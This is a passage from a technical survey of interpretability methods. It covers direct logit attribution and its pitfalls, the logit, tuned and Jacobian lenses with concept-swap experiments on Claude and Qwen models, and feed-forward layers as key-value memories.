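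*READ* (2026) examines this problem in a video model that uses a selective scan, a recurrent alternative to attention, but has the same kind of residual stream and final normalisation as a transformer. Between 32% and 44% of the score direction pointed along the stream itself, and changing the stream's length does not affect the score. Using the gradient of the normalised score at the final vector would remove that part, but a gradient is accurate only for small changes, and the median block moved the stream by 23.8% of its length and the first block by 97%.

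*READ* instead adds up the gradient along the path that the stream takes through each block. If $r$ is the stream before the block, $m$ what the block adds and $g$ the normalised score, the block's credit is:

$$\int_0^1\nabla g(r+\alpha m)\cdot m\,d\alpha=g(r+m)-g(r)$$

This needs no further runs of the model, and the credits add up to the total change in the score. But a component's credit now depends on what was in the stream before it. In the example, the head gets 0.506 if the stream was already (1, 4), but 0.632 if it was (0, 4) and a later component added (1, 0).

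### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much the frozen scale matters for real attention heads. They compared each head's credit with its direct effect, computed by subtracting the head's output from the final vector and normalising again. In GPT-2 small, the average gap was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The gap in the two-dimensional example is 12%.

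This may overstate the problem for the heads that researchers care about most. The change of scale multiplies the whole logit, so it can cause a large relative error for a head whose effect is tiny. Baroni and colleagues also measured single logits, and the error should often be smaller for a logit difference, because anything the two logits share cancels before the change of scale can enlarge it.

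They then removed the cause of the error by replacing $\sigma$ with a fixed average. They did this in one normalisation step at a time and fine-tuned the model after each replacement, because replacing all of them at once broke it irreparably. An extra training penalty kept $\sigma$ similar across tokens. Normalisation in the resulting GPT-2 is a linear map, so the credit equals the direct effect, with zero error. Ordinary fine-tuning without this change left an error of 58%.

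The table shows how much higher the altered models' prediction loss was than that of the better comparison model, either the original or an ordinarily fine-tuned one. The filtered Pile excludes texts containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the fine-tuning dataset.

| Model | Extra loss on OpenWebText | Extra loss on the filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.025 | 0.096 |
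| GPT-2 large | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.025 | 0.025 |

An extra loss of 0.1 means the model gives the correct token roughly 10% less probability on average. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap. On the unfiltered Pile, the altered GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the medians were close (1.09 and 1.01). A very small number of texts caused the high average, apparently because the model gave extremely high probability to wrong tokens.

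All the altered models were overconfident, which suggests that normalisation helps GPT-2 regulate its confidence. Earlier researchers had found "confidence neurons" in the last feed-forward layer, which write large vectors but affect all logits about equally. Like (0, 2) in the example, such a vector can change the score through $\sigma$ but gets little credit, because freezing the scale leaves this effect out. Replacing the activations of three of these neurons with their averages raised the loss of the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect on the altered version.

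Removing LayerNorm didn't make attribution patching more accurate on indirect-object sentences. Attribution patching estimates effects through the whole network, and Baroni and colleagues conclude that its errors probably come from other non-linear steps. They warn that the altered models resemble the originals but don't match them exactly, so an attribution that is exact for one may not be exact for the other. They worked only with GPT-2, so their results don't establish that the procedure would take as little compute on a current model.

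### Later layers that compensate

A component's credit can differ from the effect of ablating it because of normalisation, and also because later components respond to the ablation. The direct effect is the change in the logit from replacing a component's output while holding all other outputs fixed. An ablation measures the total effect, which includes the later components' responses.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating a layer usually did less damage than the layer's credit implied, even though ablation also deprives later layers of useful information. This held for most prompts and layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport an athlete plays, and replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts. They named the effect after the monster that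 grows new heads because other layers can compensate for the ablated one. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer.

Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also compensated by lowering it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was missing. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup name movers arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but this Chinchilla model was trained without dropout.

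Rushing and Nanda studied the same phenomenon, self-repair, in single heads on ordinary text across several model families. If a head has a credit of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

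Some of this repair is a by-product of the experiment. Ablating a head usually shortens the final vector, so normalisation enlarges what is left, as in the worked example. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, had the most effect, this happened on 91% when the head's output was replaced with output from other text, and on all of them when it was replaced with zeros. As a rough indication, Rushing and Nanda estimate that the change of scale makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They recommend not using zeros as the replacement, or holding the scale fixed during an ablation.

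The rest may arise because several components can do the same job. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the regular name movers receive, the backups began to copy names too. This fits the hypothesis that each layer refines the current prediction, so a later head changes it less when an earlier head has already improved it. But the hypothesis can't apply to every head, because previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired in this way.

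Self-repair is a reason not to rely on ablation alone, and in this respect it favours direct logit attribution. If one head copied "Mary" and another would have done so in its absence, ablating the first head can make it look unimportant, even though it produced the answer in the actual run. Direct logit attribution still credits the first head for its contribution.

### Components that erase earlier output

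A large credit can also be misleading if a later component removes what an earlier one wrote. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. The head's credit is 1, but removing the head would also remove the neuron's subtraction, so the logit would fall by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons often accounts for much of this effect, though usually different neurons for different prompts.

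Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, traced such a case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction to one head in the first layer, and together they typically removed 91% of its output. To check that the six heads were responding to the first-layer head, the researchers subtracted its output from the inputs used to compute the six heads' value vectors, and most of the erasure disappeared.

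They then looked for prompts on which the erased head would receive misleading credit. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the head gets credit for favouring "bottom" over "top". But its credit stayed about the same when they replaced its input with unrelated text, so the head was writing in that direction regardless of the prompt. The credits of four other highly ranked heads changed sharply in the same test, as expected if they were using the prompt.

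The full list of terms is still correct in such a case because it includes the negative credits of the erasing heads, but it is a mistake to interpret the large positive term without them. Across ordinary text, the head's credit and that of its erasers had a correlation of −0.70, though Janiak and colleagues studied only one head in a small model. Averaging over prompts with different correct answers can remove some spurious credits, because a head that always promotes "bottom" will be wrong on most of those prompts.

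Large terms that cancel seem to be common in bigger models too, though not all of them are necessarily erasure. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) split logits into contributions from single neurons and single attention-head channels in 18 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The negative terms added up to a median of seven times the net score. At that ratio, a net score of 10 would come from negative terms totaling −70 and positive terms totaling +80.

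This makes it hard to say how many components a prediction depends on. Accounting for 90% of the absolute values in that example takes terms worth 135, and reaching 90% in Oskin's models took thousands of components. Accounting for 90% of the net score takes terms worth only 9, and a few dozen components were enough in the models. The smaller component count looks better for interpretability, but it ignores most of the positive terms and all of the negative ones.

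Oskin therefore tested small sets directly in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. Keeping eight components at the last position and setting all others there to zero still produced the same token, whereas keeping eight random components did so on none of 115 predictions. This is better evidence than the arithmetic alone, but the experiment left the earlier positions intact, so the eight components could still use everything the model had computed there.

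### Effects that pass through other components

Direct logit attribution credits a component only for what it writes at the last position. If a feed-forward layer adds information about France at the position of "France", it gets no credit, even if the answer depends on that information. The credit goes to the attention head that carries the information to the last position, "is". Splitting the head's credit by source token identifies "France", but not the layer that supplied the information.

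Components at the last position can also receive little credit if their output matters only to later layers. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers often had a large total effect, although those layers had almost no direct effect. The low credit correctly measures their direct contribution to the answer, but it doesn't mean the model could do without them.

### When to trust the split

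The split is safest for comparing components near the output, where few layers remain to erase or replace what a component wrote. The scale problem may also be smaller there in some current models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half change the residual stream much less, relative to its length, than earlier layers do. Removing one of these later layers should therefore barely alter $\sigma$. The last few layers are an exception, and they often have the largest credits.

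Researchers still use such approximations. *CoRect* (2026), a method for handling conflicts between a model's stored knowledge and its context, treats normalisation as locally linear. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits a logit between two parts of a prompt while "ignoring layer normalization". Leaving out $\sigma$ doesn't change the ranking of terms within a single prediction, because $\sigma$ divides them all by the same number, but it can make comparisons of credits between prompts misleading. Leaving out $\gamma$ can change the ranking even within a single prediction.

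Testing what would happen without a component requires an intervention, ideally one that replaces the component's output with its output on similar text. For this reason, Janiak and colleagues recommend using activation patching alongside direct logit attribution. In the indirect-object circuit, ablation alone would understate the name movers' contribution, because backup heads can compensate for their removal. Direct logit attribution alone would miss much of the effect that the S-inhibition heads have through the name movers' queries.

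## Reading the residual stream as words

Direct logit attribution multiplies each component's output by the unembedding. The same multiplication works on the running total, which is the residual stream vector as it stands after layer $l$. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 and called it the logit lens. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to a vector from the middle of the network, as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

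$$\text{LogitLens}(x_i^l)=\operatorname{softmax}\left(\text{norm}(x_i^l)\,W_U\right)$$

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, though researchers usually look only at the top few. The lens gives one ranked list per layer for the token "is" in "The capital of France is", so a researcher can find the layer where "Paris" first reaches the top. Researchers now use "lens" for any method that turns a mid-layer vector into such a list. They also apply the same projection to the output vectors of single neurons.

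### The assumption of shared coordinates

During training, the model applies the unembedding only to the last layer's vector. The logit lens therefore assumes that the direction for "Paris" at the last layer means the same thing in the middle of the network. This is somewhat plausible because whatever a layer writes to the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it. But an early layer can store "France" in any direction, as long as a later layer converts it before the unembedding.

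Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the unembedding takes the score for "France" from the first coordinate and the score for "the" from the second. A middle layer stores the idea of France as (0, 1), and a later layer turns that into (1, 0). The model's final output favours "France", but the logit lens applied to the middle layer gives "the".

The logit lens works best in late layers and often returns meaningless fragments in early ones. On some models it fails more widely. Belrose and colleagues reported in 2023 that on BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top token in many layers was just the input token at that position.

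### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed a correction that they called the tuned lens. For each layer, they train a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ to translate that layer's vectors into the coordinates of the last one:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(x_i^l)=\operatorname{softmax}\left(\text{norm}(x_i^lA_l+b_l)\,W_U\right)$$

Training leaves the model fixed and adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimize the KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones.

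The tuned lens's best forecast of the output may be a poor description of the current layer. Suppose a middle layer encodes that a question is about Mars, and later layers will look up the planet's colour. If "Mars" often leads to "red", the most accurate translation turns "Mars" into "red", so the tuned lens gives "red" before the model has computed it.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared the tuned lens and the logit lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On a prompt that required the model to identify Mars and then its colour, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. The logit lens returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before 58% of the depth, and gave "Mars" and then "red" only in later layers.

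They also found that in roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from $b_l$, which is the same for every input. The tuned lens can therefore seem to work in early layers by predicting what usually comes next, without using the vector it is supposed to interpret.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed another correction, which uses the model's own later layers instead of a trained translation. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how much each coordinate of the final vector at position $t$ would change if someone slightly changed each coordinate of the layer-$l$ vector at position $s$. The Jacobian lens averages these matrices and then applies the usual final steps:

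$$J_l=\mathbb{E}_{s,\;t\ge s,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x_t^L}{\partial x_s^l}\right],\qquad \text{JLens}(x_i^l)=\operatorname{softmax}\left(\text{norm}(x_i^lJ_l^{\top})\,W_U\right)$$

The average covers every source position $s$, every target position $t$ from $s$ onwards, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, drawn from data similar to pretraining data. This produces one square matrix per layer. Afterwards, applying the lens takes only a matrix multiplication and the unembedding.

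The residual stream explains how this relates to the logit lens. The final vector is the layer-$l$ vector plus everything that later layers add, so when $t=s$ the derivative splits in two:

$$\frac{\partial x_s^L}{\partial x_s^l}=I+\sum_{m=l+1}^{L}\frac{\partial\left(\text{Attn}_s^m+\text{FFN}_s^m\right)}{\partial x_s^l}$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents what the stream carries forward unchanged, and the sum represents how later layers respond. The logit lens sets $J_l=I$, which ignores that response. Few layers remain near the end of the network, so the two lenses nearly agree there. In the two-dimensional example, the Jacobian includes the later layer's conversion of (0, 1) into (1, 0), so the Jacobian lens correctly gives "France".

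Positions after $s$ have no identity term, because information can reach them only through attention. Including these positions lets the lens find words that the model may use later but not immediately. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. Nanda notes that versions of the lens restricted to the same position scored only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured gain comes from later positions.

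### Why the average matters

A Jacobian from a single context mixes what a vector represents with how the model uses it in that context. Suppose strengthening "France" in the residual stream always raises the score of the word "France" by 1. It also raises "Paris" by 3 in a question about capitals, "French" by 3 in a text about languages, and "Europe" and "euro" by 3 in two other texts, respectively. In each context, the associated word's score rises most, but averaged over all four, "France" rises by 1 and each of the others by 0.75.

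Nanda offers a second reason why derivatives work better than the tuned lens's regression. The regression learns to predict what the model will represent at the last layer, including the results of any computation in between, while a derivative describes an infinitely small change, which is too small to set off new computation. This explanation is incomplete, because a small change still passes through any later neuron that is already active. But most of the 1,000 texts have nothing to do with France, so the neurons that look up facts about it should mostly be inactive and contribute little to the average.

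The average needs little text. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, the lens did better than the other two with only 10 prompts. Using few prompts saves computation because each prompt requires one backward pass for every dimension of the residual stream. Ten prompts would take 7,680 passes for GPT-2 small. Nanda's team computed a lens from four prompts for Qwen3.5-397B, a far larger model, in about an hour on eight H200 processors.

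Gurnee and colleagues also tried variations of the method, none of which changed the results much. Stopping the derivatives one layer before the end slightly improved the word lists, perhaps because the last layer mostly adjusts the next-token prediction. Holding the attention patterns fixed sometimes made the directions more effective in interventions.

### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to compute a known concept that neither appears in the text nor is the next token, such as Mars in the question about its colour. A lens passes if it ranks the concept among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, and the overall score combines results for many values of $k$.

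The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and word associations, but substantial for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, planned rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing in the association and rhyme prompts, where the researchers applied the lenses at a full stop or a line break and the next token gave little information about the concept.

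This scoring may understate the Jacobian lens's advantage in the middle layers. Nanda notes that a concept often stays in the residual stream until the late layers, where the logit lens can also detect it.

The lenses ranked differently at predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens did best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Agreement with the model's output is therefore a poor way to choose a lens for finding intermediate steps.

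A lens can also list the right word even if its direction for that word isn't the one the model uses in its computation. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the residual stream. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output probabilities about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the direction from either of the other two lenses.

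### Swapping spiders for ants

The Jacobian lens gives each vocabulary token $w$ a direction $v_w$ in the residual stream at each layer. The dot product of the stream with $v_w$ is the token's score before normalisation. To replace one concept with another, Gurnee and colleagues write the stream as a combination of two such directions and a remainder $r$ that is orthogonal to both. They then exchange the two coefficients:

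$$x=c_1v_{\text{spider}}+c_2v_{\text{ant}}+r\quad\longrightarrow\quad x'=c_2v_{\text{spider}}+c_1v_{\text{ant}}+r$$

The prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens found "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that fits the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the other lenses' directions succeeded less often in all three models.

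The direction for "spider" might partly contain "8", so the swap could change the answer without affecting any reasoning about animals. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, in different layers. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the animal before it computed the number of legs.

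They also tested whether the lens directions contain the part of the representation that matters. They built a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept in different ways. They split each direction into a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance. The table gives the results of swapping each part on 90 two-step questions.

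| What they swapped | Answers that changed to fit the new concept |
|---|---|
| The two lens directions | 60% |
| The part of the independent direction that lens directions can express | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the lens directions.

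Some of these results are to be expected, because Gurnee and colleagues choose the lens directions for their effect on what the model says. In another experiment, they asked Sonnet to name an item from a category, such as a sport. Swapping lens directions put the substitute among the top five answers on 88% of trials, which mainly confirms that the directions have the effect they were chosen for. The spider example is stronger evidence, because the model answered "6" rather than "ant".

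### What a word in the list tells a researcher

Finding a word in a lens doesn't show that the model is using it for the current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or notice a sentence in another language. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The swap didn't affect the other two tasks, and the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence.

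A word's absence from the lens is also inconclusive. When Sonnet continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked Sonnet how long a line was, and swapping them changed its answer.

Removing many lens directions at once had similar effects. At each position, the researchers removed the ten most active directions, except any for words the model was about to produce. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely changed. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the unaltered Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on mathematical word problems fell much less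 when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep intermediate results in the stream.

The lens covers a small but influential part of the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 lens directions are active at a typical position in the middle layers, and that these directions never account for more than 10% of the stream's variance. They compare this part of the stream to the "global workspace" in a theory of consciousness, but the lens works the same way whether or not the comparison holds.

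### Unreadable layers and missing words

In roughly the first third of the network, the Jacobian lens returns noise, as the logit lens does. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to find what is there. The average Jacobian approximates all the later layers, so it is probably least accurate in the early ones. Even in the middle layers, some of the lens's word lists make no sense to them. A lens ranks the whole vocabulary for any vector, so it returns top words even for a vector that has no meaning in words.

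The lens is also a first-order approximation, so it can be inaccurate for large changes, as attribution patching can. Nanda expects such errors to matter more for interventions than for reading. Intervening along an inexact direction removes only part of a concept, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also amplifies the error.

The ranking can favour certain words. If English tokens have longer vectors in the unembedding, for example, their scores will vary more and they will top the list more often. Nanda suggests this as one reason to be cautious about a result in which English words appeared in Sonnet's middle layers while it was answering in Chinese. But Gurnee and colleagues changed the Chinese answer by swapping the English words, which is better evidence than the list alone.

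Each of the lens's directions also corresponds to only a single token. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so the lens returns only "black", and the reader has to guess the rest. Nor does the lens show how the words it lists are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together whether or not the model has connected them.

This limit may explain some failed swaps. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals or number words in 16 kinds of question, such as those asking for a country's capital or language. The right answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers elsewhere in the stream, or represent them in directions that don't match their tokens.

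### Longer words and phrases

Gurnee and colleagues propose two refinements. The template lens gives a direction to each of about 12,700 common words, however many tokens they take. For each word $w$, Claude writes short passages that lead up to it without using it. The researchers average the model's activations at the end of these passages to get $\mu_w$, and compare this with the average $\mu$ over all words:

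$$t_w=(\mu_w-\mu)\,(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. Multiplying by its inverse keeps highly variable coordinates from dominating. The small number $\lambda$ makes the inverse stable.

The template lens found "photosynthesis" where the Jacobian lens had found only "phot". Replacing the "Tchaikovsky" direction with the "Beethoven" direction changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German, but swapping the first fragments of the two names did not. The two lenses performed about equally well on single-token concepts. So researchers don't need to compute derivatives to find directions that affect the model's answers.

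But the template lens has some of the tuned lens's weaknesses. It sometimes gives the final answer too early, and it produces the same few words for many unrelated texts. Even at the last layer, its top ten words included the model's next word only 67% of the time. Each new word also requires a few hundred runs of the model.

The oracle lens describes an activation in short phrases rather than words from a fixed vocabulary. One model proposes the phrases, and another turns each phrase into a direction. Training rewards the first model for phrases whose directions add up to something close to the original activation. When a user reported taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the phrases from before the model's reply included "this dosage be toxic". In Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in rescaled activations. The method takes much more compute than the other lenses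 because it requires training two additional models.

Patchscopes, which Barez and colleagues group with the lenses, use the language model to describe a vector. An experimenter copies the vector into one position in the model's run on a second prompt, which is written so that the model will explain or repeat whatever is at that position. The model then continues the text, so its answer can be a whole phrase. However, the model also draws on the second prompt and on its general knowledge, so the description may include things that weren't in the vector. Gurnee and colleagues see this risk in all methods that describe activations in free text.

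### Tests on open models

Outsiders can't inspect the models used in the experiments on Claude, so Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a Jacobian lens for an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, from 25 prompts. They skipped the first four tokens of each prompt because those tokens had unusually long vectors, as you would expect from the massive activations at attention sinks.

In the replication on Qwen, the multilingual and misspelling tests worked much as they had on Claude, but the rhyme and arithmetic tests failed. The arithmetic results had been particularly clear on Opus 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. Nanda says the failures could come from mistakes in the replication or from Qwen being a weaker model.

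On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. One would expect this if the swap worked through the similarity between, say, "France" and "Paris" rather than through a separate reasoning step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and included many such closely related pairs. He still accepts the result on Claude, where swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer.

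The Qwen results also show how much a lens depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's tokens include whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Such tokens appeared in the lens output for ambiguous texts, such as crossword clues and lines of verse that first looked like prose. When the researchers suppressed them, Qwen was more likely to miss a pun. It answered a joke about a boiled egg being "hard to beat" with a list of the nutritional benefits of eggs. An English-language model might have a similar representation but no single token for it. Nanda calls these findings preliminary.

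Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, applied the lens to Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. They wrote prompts that planted a falsehood about each of 25 facts in five different ways. In 25 of these prompts, the model repeated the falsehood even though the lens ranked the true answer highly. Removing the falsehood's lens direction from the stream restored the correct answer in 11 of those 25. Removing a random direction, or the direction of an unrelated word, restored none.

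Davide and Collovà also trained a linear probe to distinguish true from false statements, which reached 77% accuracy, but removing its direction didn't restore any answers. They see this as an example of the familiar gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. The comparison with the lens is uneven, though, because the probe's direction represents truth in general, while the lens's direction represents one particular false word. Blocking that word may simply have led the model to output its second choice, which was right in 11 cases.

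The experiment also does not show that the Jacobian was necessary, since Davide and Collovà describe the effective directions as coming from either the Jacobian lens or the plain unembedding. Gurnee and colleagues also call the logit lens very useful in practice, despite its noise in early layers. Nanda prefers the Jacobian lens because it requires little more than the logit lens does, but he expects many false positives from it. He recommends it mainly for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour, which researchers must then test by other means.

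## Feed-forward layers as stores of patterns and facts

A lens turns a residual stream vector into a list of words, but it doesn't show which component contributed them. Researchers have mostly suspected that facts come from the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard Transformer layer. If the residual stream has $d$ dimensions, the attention matrices have $4d^2$ entries and the feed-forward matrices have $8d^2$.

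The layer's output is the sum of its neurons' output vectors, each scaled by that neuron's activation. The activation depends on the layer's input $x$:

$$n_u=g\left(x\cdot w_{\text{in},u}\right)$$

The vector $w_{\text{in},u}$ is neuron $u$'s column of the input matrix, and the neuron becomes active when $x$ has a large enough component in that direction. Llama, Qwen and many other current models compute each neuron's activation from two input vectors instead of one, but they sum the output vectors in the same way.

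Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that this weighted sum nearly matches the formula of a key-value memory. Such a memory compares an input with stored keys and returns a sum of the associated values, weighted by how well each key matches. The only difference is that the memory uses softmax to make the weights add up to 1. A neuron's input vector acts as the key and its output vector as the value. These keys and values are unrelated to those in attention heads.

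### Texts that activate a neuron

Geva and colleagues tested whether the neurons store recognisable patterns, since the similar formula alone doesn't show that they do. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, they sampled 10 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer and collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that activated each neuron most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the sentence beginnings.

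Patterns of wording dominated in layers 1 to 9, and patterns of meaning in layers 10 to 16. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to texts ending in "substitutes". A neuron in layer 13 responded to texts that broke off partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in the last layer responded to texts about television shows. A test without human judges also found that removing the last token of a text changed a neuron's activation less in the upper layers, so those neurons depended less on exact wording.

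The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, which doesn't fit well with the idea of one entry per neuron. They also saw only the texts that activated each neuron most strongly. A neuron may respond to quite different things when it activates more weakly, and these weaker activations also add to the layer's output.

### Words that a neuron promotes

A neuron's output vector is the same for every text, so a researcher can multiply it by the unembedding once and get a score for each word in the vocabulary. The neuron's contribution to the logit of word $w$ is this score times the activation:

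$$n_u\,\left(w_{\text{out},u}\,W_U[:,w]\right)$$

Suppose two neurons are active. The first has an activation of 2.0 and raises the logit of "Paris" by 0.5 per unit of activation, so it contributes 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0. The second has an activation of 0.3 and raises the logit by 2.0 per unit, so it contributes 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6. The first neuron contributes more in this text even though the second's output vector promotes "Paris" more strongly, so the output vectors alone don't show which neuron had the larger effect. Together the neurons add 1.6 to the logit, which makes "Paris" about five times as likely relative to a word whose logit they leave unchanged. Like direct logit attribution, this calculation either ignores normalisation or holds its scale fixed.

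In the 2020 study, Geva and colleagues compared each neuron's top-scoring word with the word that followed the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but in the upper layers they matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% expected from random guessing. One neuron in layer 15 promoted "part", which was the next word in 92% of its top 50 texts, including one that ended "owing in large". The low match rate in early layers may also come from the method, because the unembedding can give misleading results for vectors from layers that use different coordinates, a problem the logit lens shares.

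*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) used a looser test than matching the exact next word. Annotators looked at the 30 top-scoring words for each output vector and marked any theme shared by at least four of the words. One vector in GPT-2 small, for example, promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". The table shows the share of top-scoring words that belonged to a theme, excluding themes made up of punctuation and very common words.

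| What the annotators read | GPT-2 small | Wikipedia model |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of single neurons | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors with similar statistics | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole feed-forward layer outputs | 11.8% | 19.7% |

Annotators saw some themes even in random lists, but far more in the lists from real vectors. The last row supports splitting the layer into neurons, since the sum of the vectors was much harder to interpret than the individual vectors. Even so, almost two thirds of the top words in GPT-2 fitted no theme. Geva and colleagues think the real share that fits a theme is higher, because many tokens are fragments of words and some themes take specialist knowledge to notice. Each vector took 8.5 minutes to annotate, so one person would need about 5,200 hours to annotate all 36,864 in GPT-2 small.

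They also examined how feed-forward layers change which word is ranked most likely. In a larger GPT-2 model, when a word rose to the top and stayed there, the layer's ten strongest neurons gave it a mean score of 1.3. When a top-ranked word was displaced, its mean score was about zero (0.1), so the neurons had mostly raised its competitors instead of lowering its score. This may not hold for every model, since McGrath and colleagues found that late feed-forward layers in Chinchilla normally lower the logit of the most likely token.

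The strongest evidence that the word lists are meaningful is an intervention in which Geva and colleagues nearly halved the toxicity of GPT-2's text by increasing the weight of only ten output vectors.

These readings describe neurons one at a time, but the layer uses hundreds at once. In the 2020 study, a typical text activated 10% to 50% of the neurons in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top word for the layer's output was not the top word for any single neuron, so the layer's prediction usually came from combining neurons.

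### Tracing and editing facts

If feed-forward layers store facts, restoring their normal output should help a model that has lost track of what the question is about. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested this with a form of activation patching that they called causal tracing, which takes three runs. The first is a normal run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong. The third run repeats the second but restores one activation to its value from the normal run. The effect of that activation is the difference in the probability of the right answer $o$:

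$$\text{IE}=P_{\text{noised, restored}}(o)-P_{\text{noised}}(o)$$

The results are averages over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs 1.6.

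Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network detect the subject at its last token and retrieve stored facts about it, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. They treated the whole output matrix as a memory, rather than assigning each fact to a neuron. In this memory, a pattern of activations $k$ across all the layer's neurons retrieves a vector $v=kW_{\text{out}}$.

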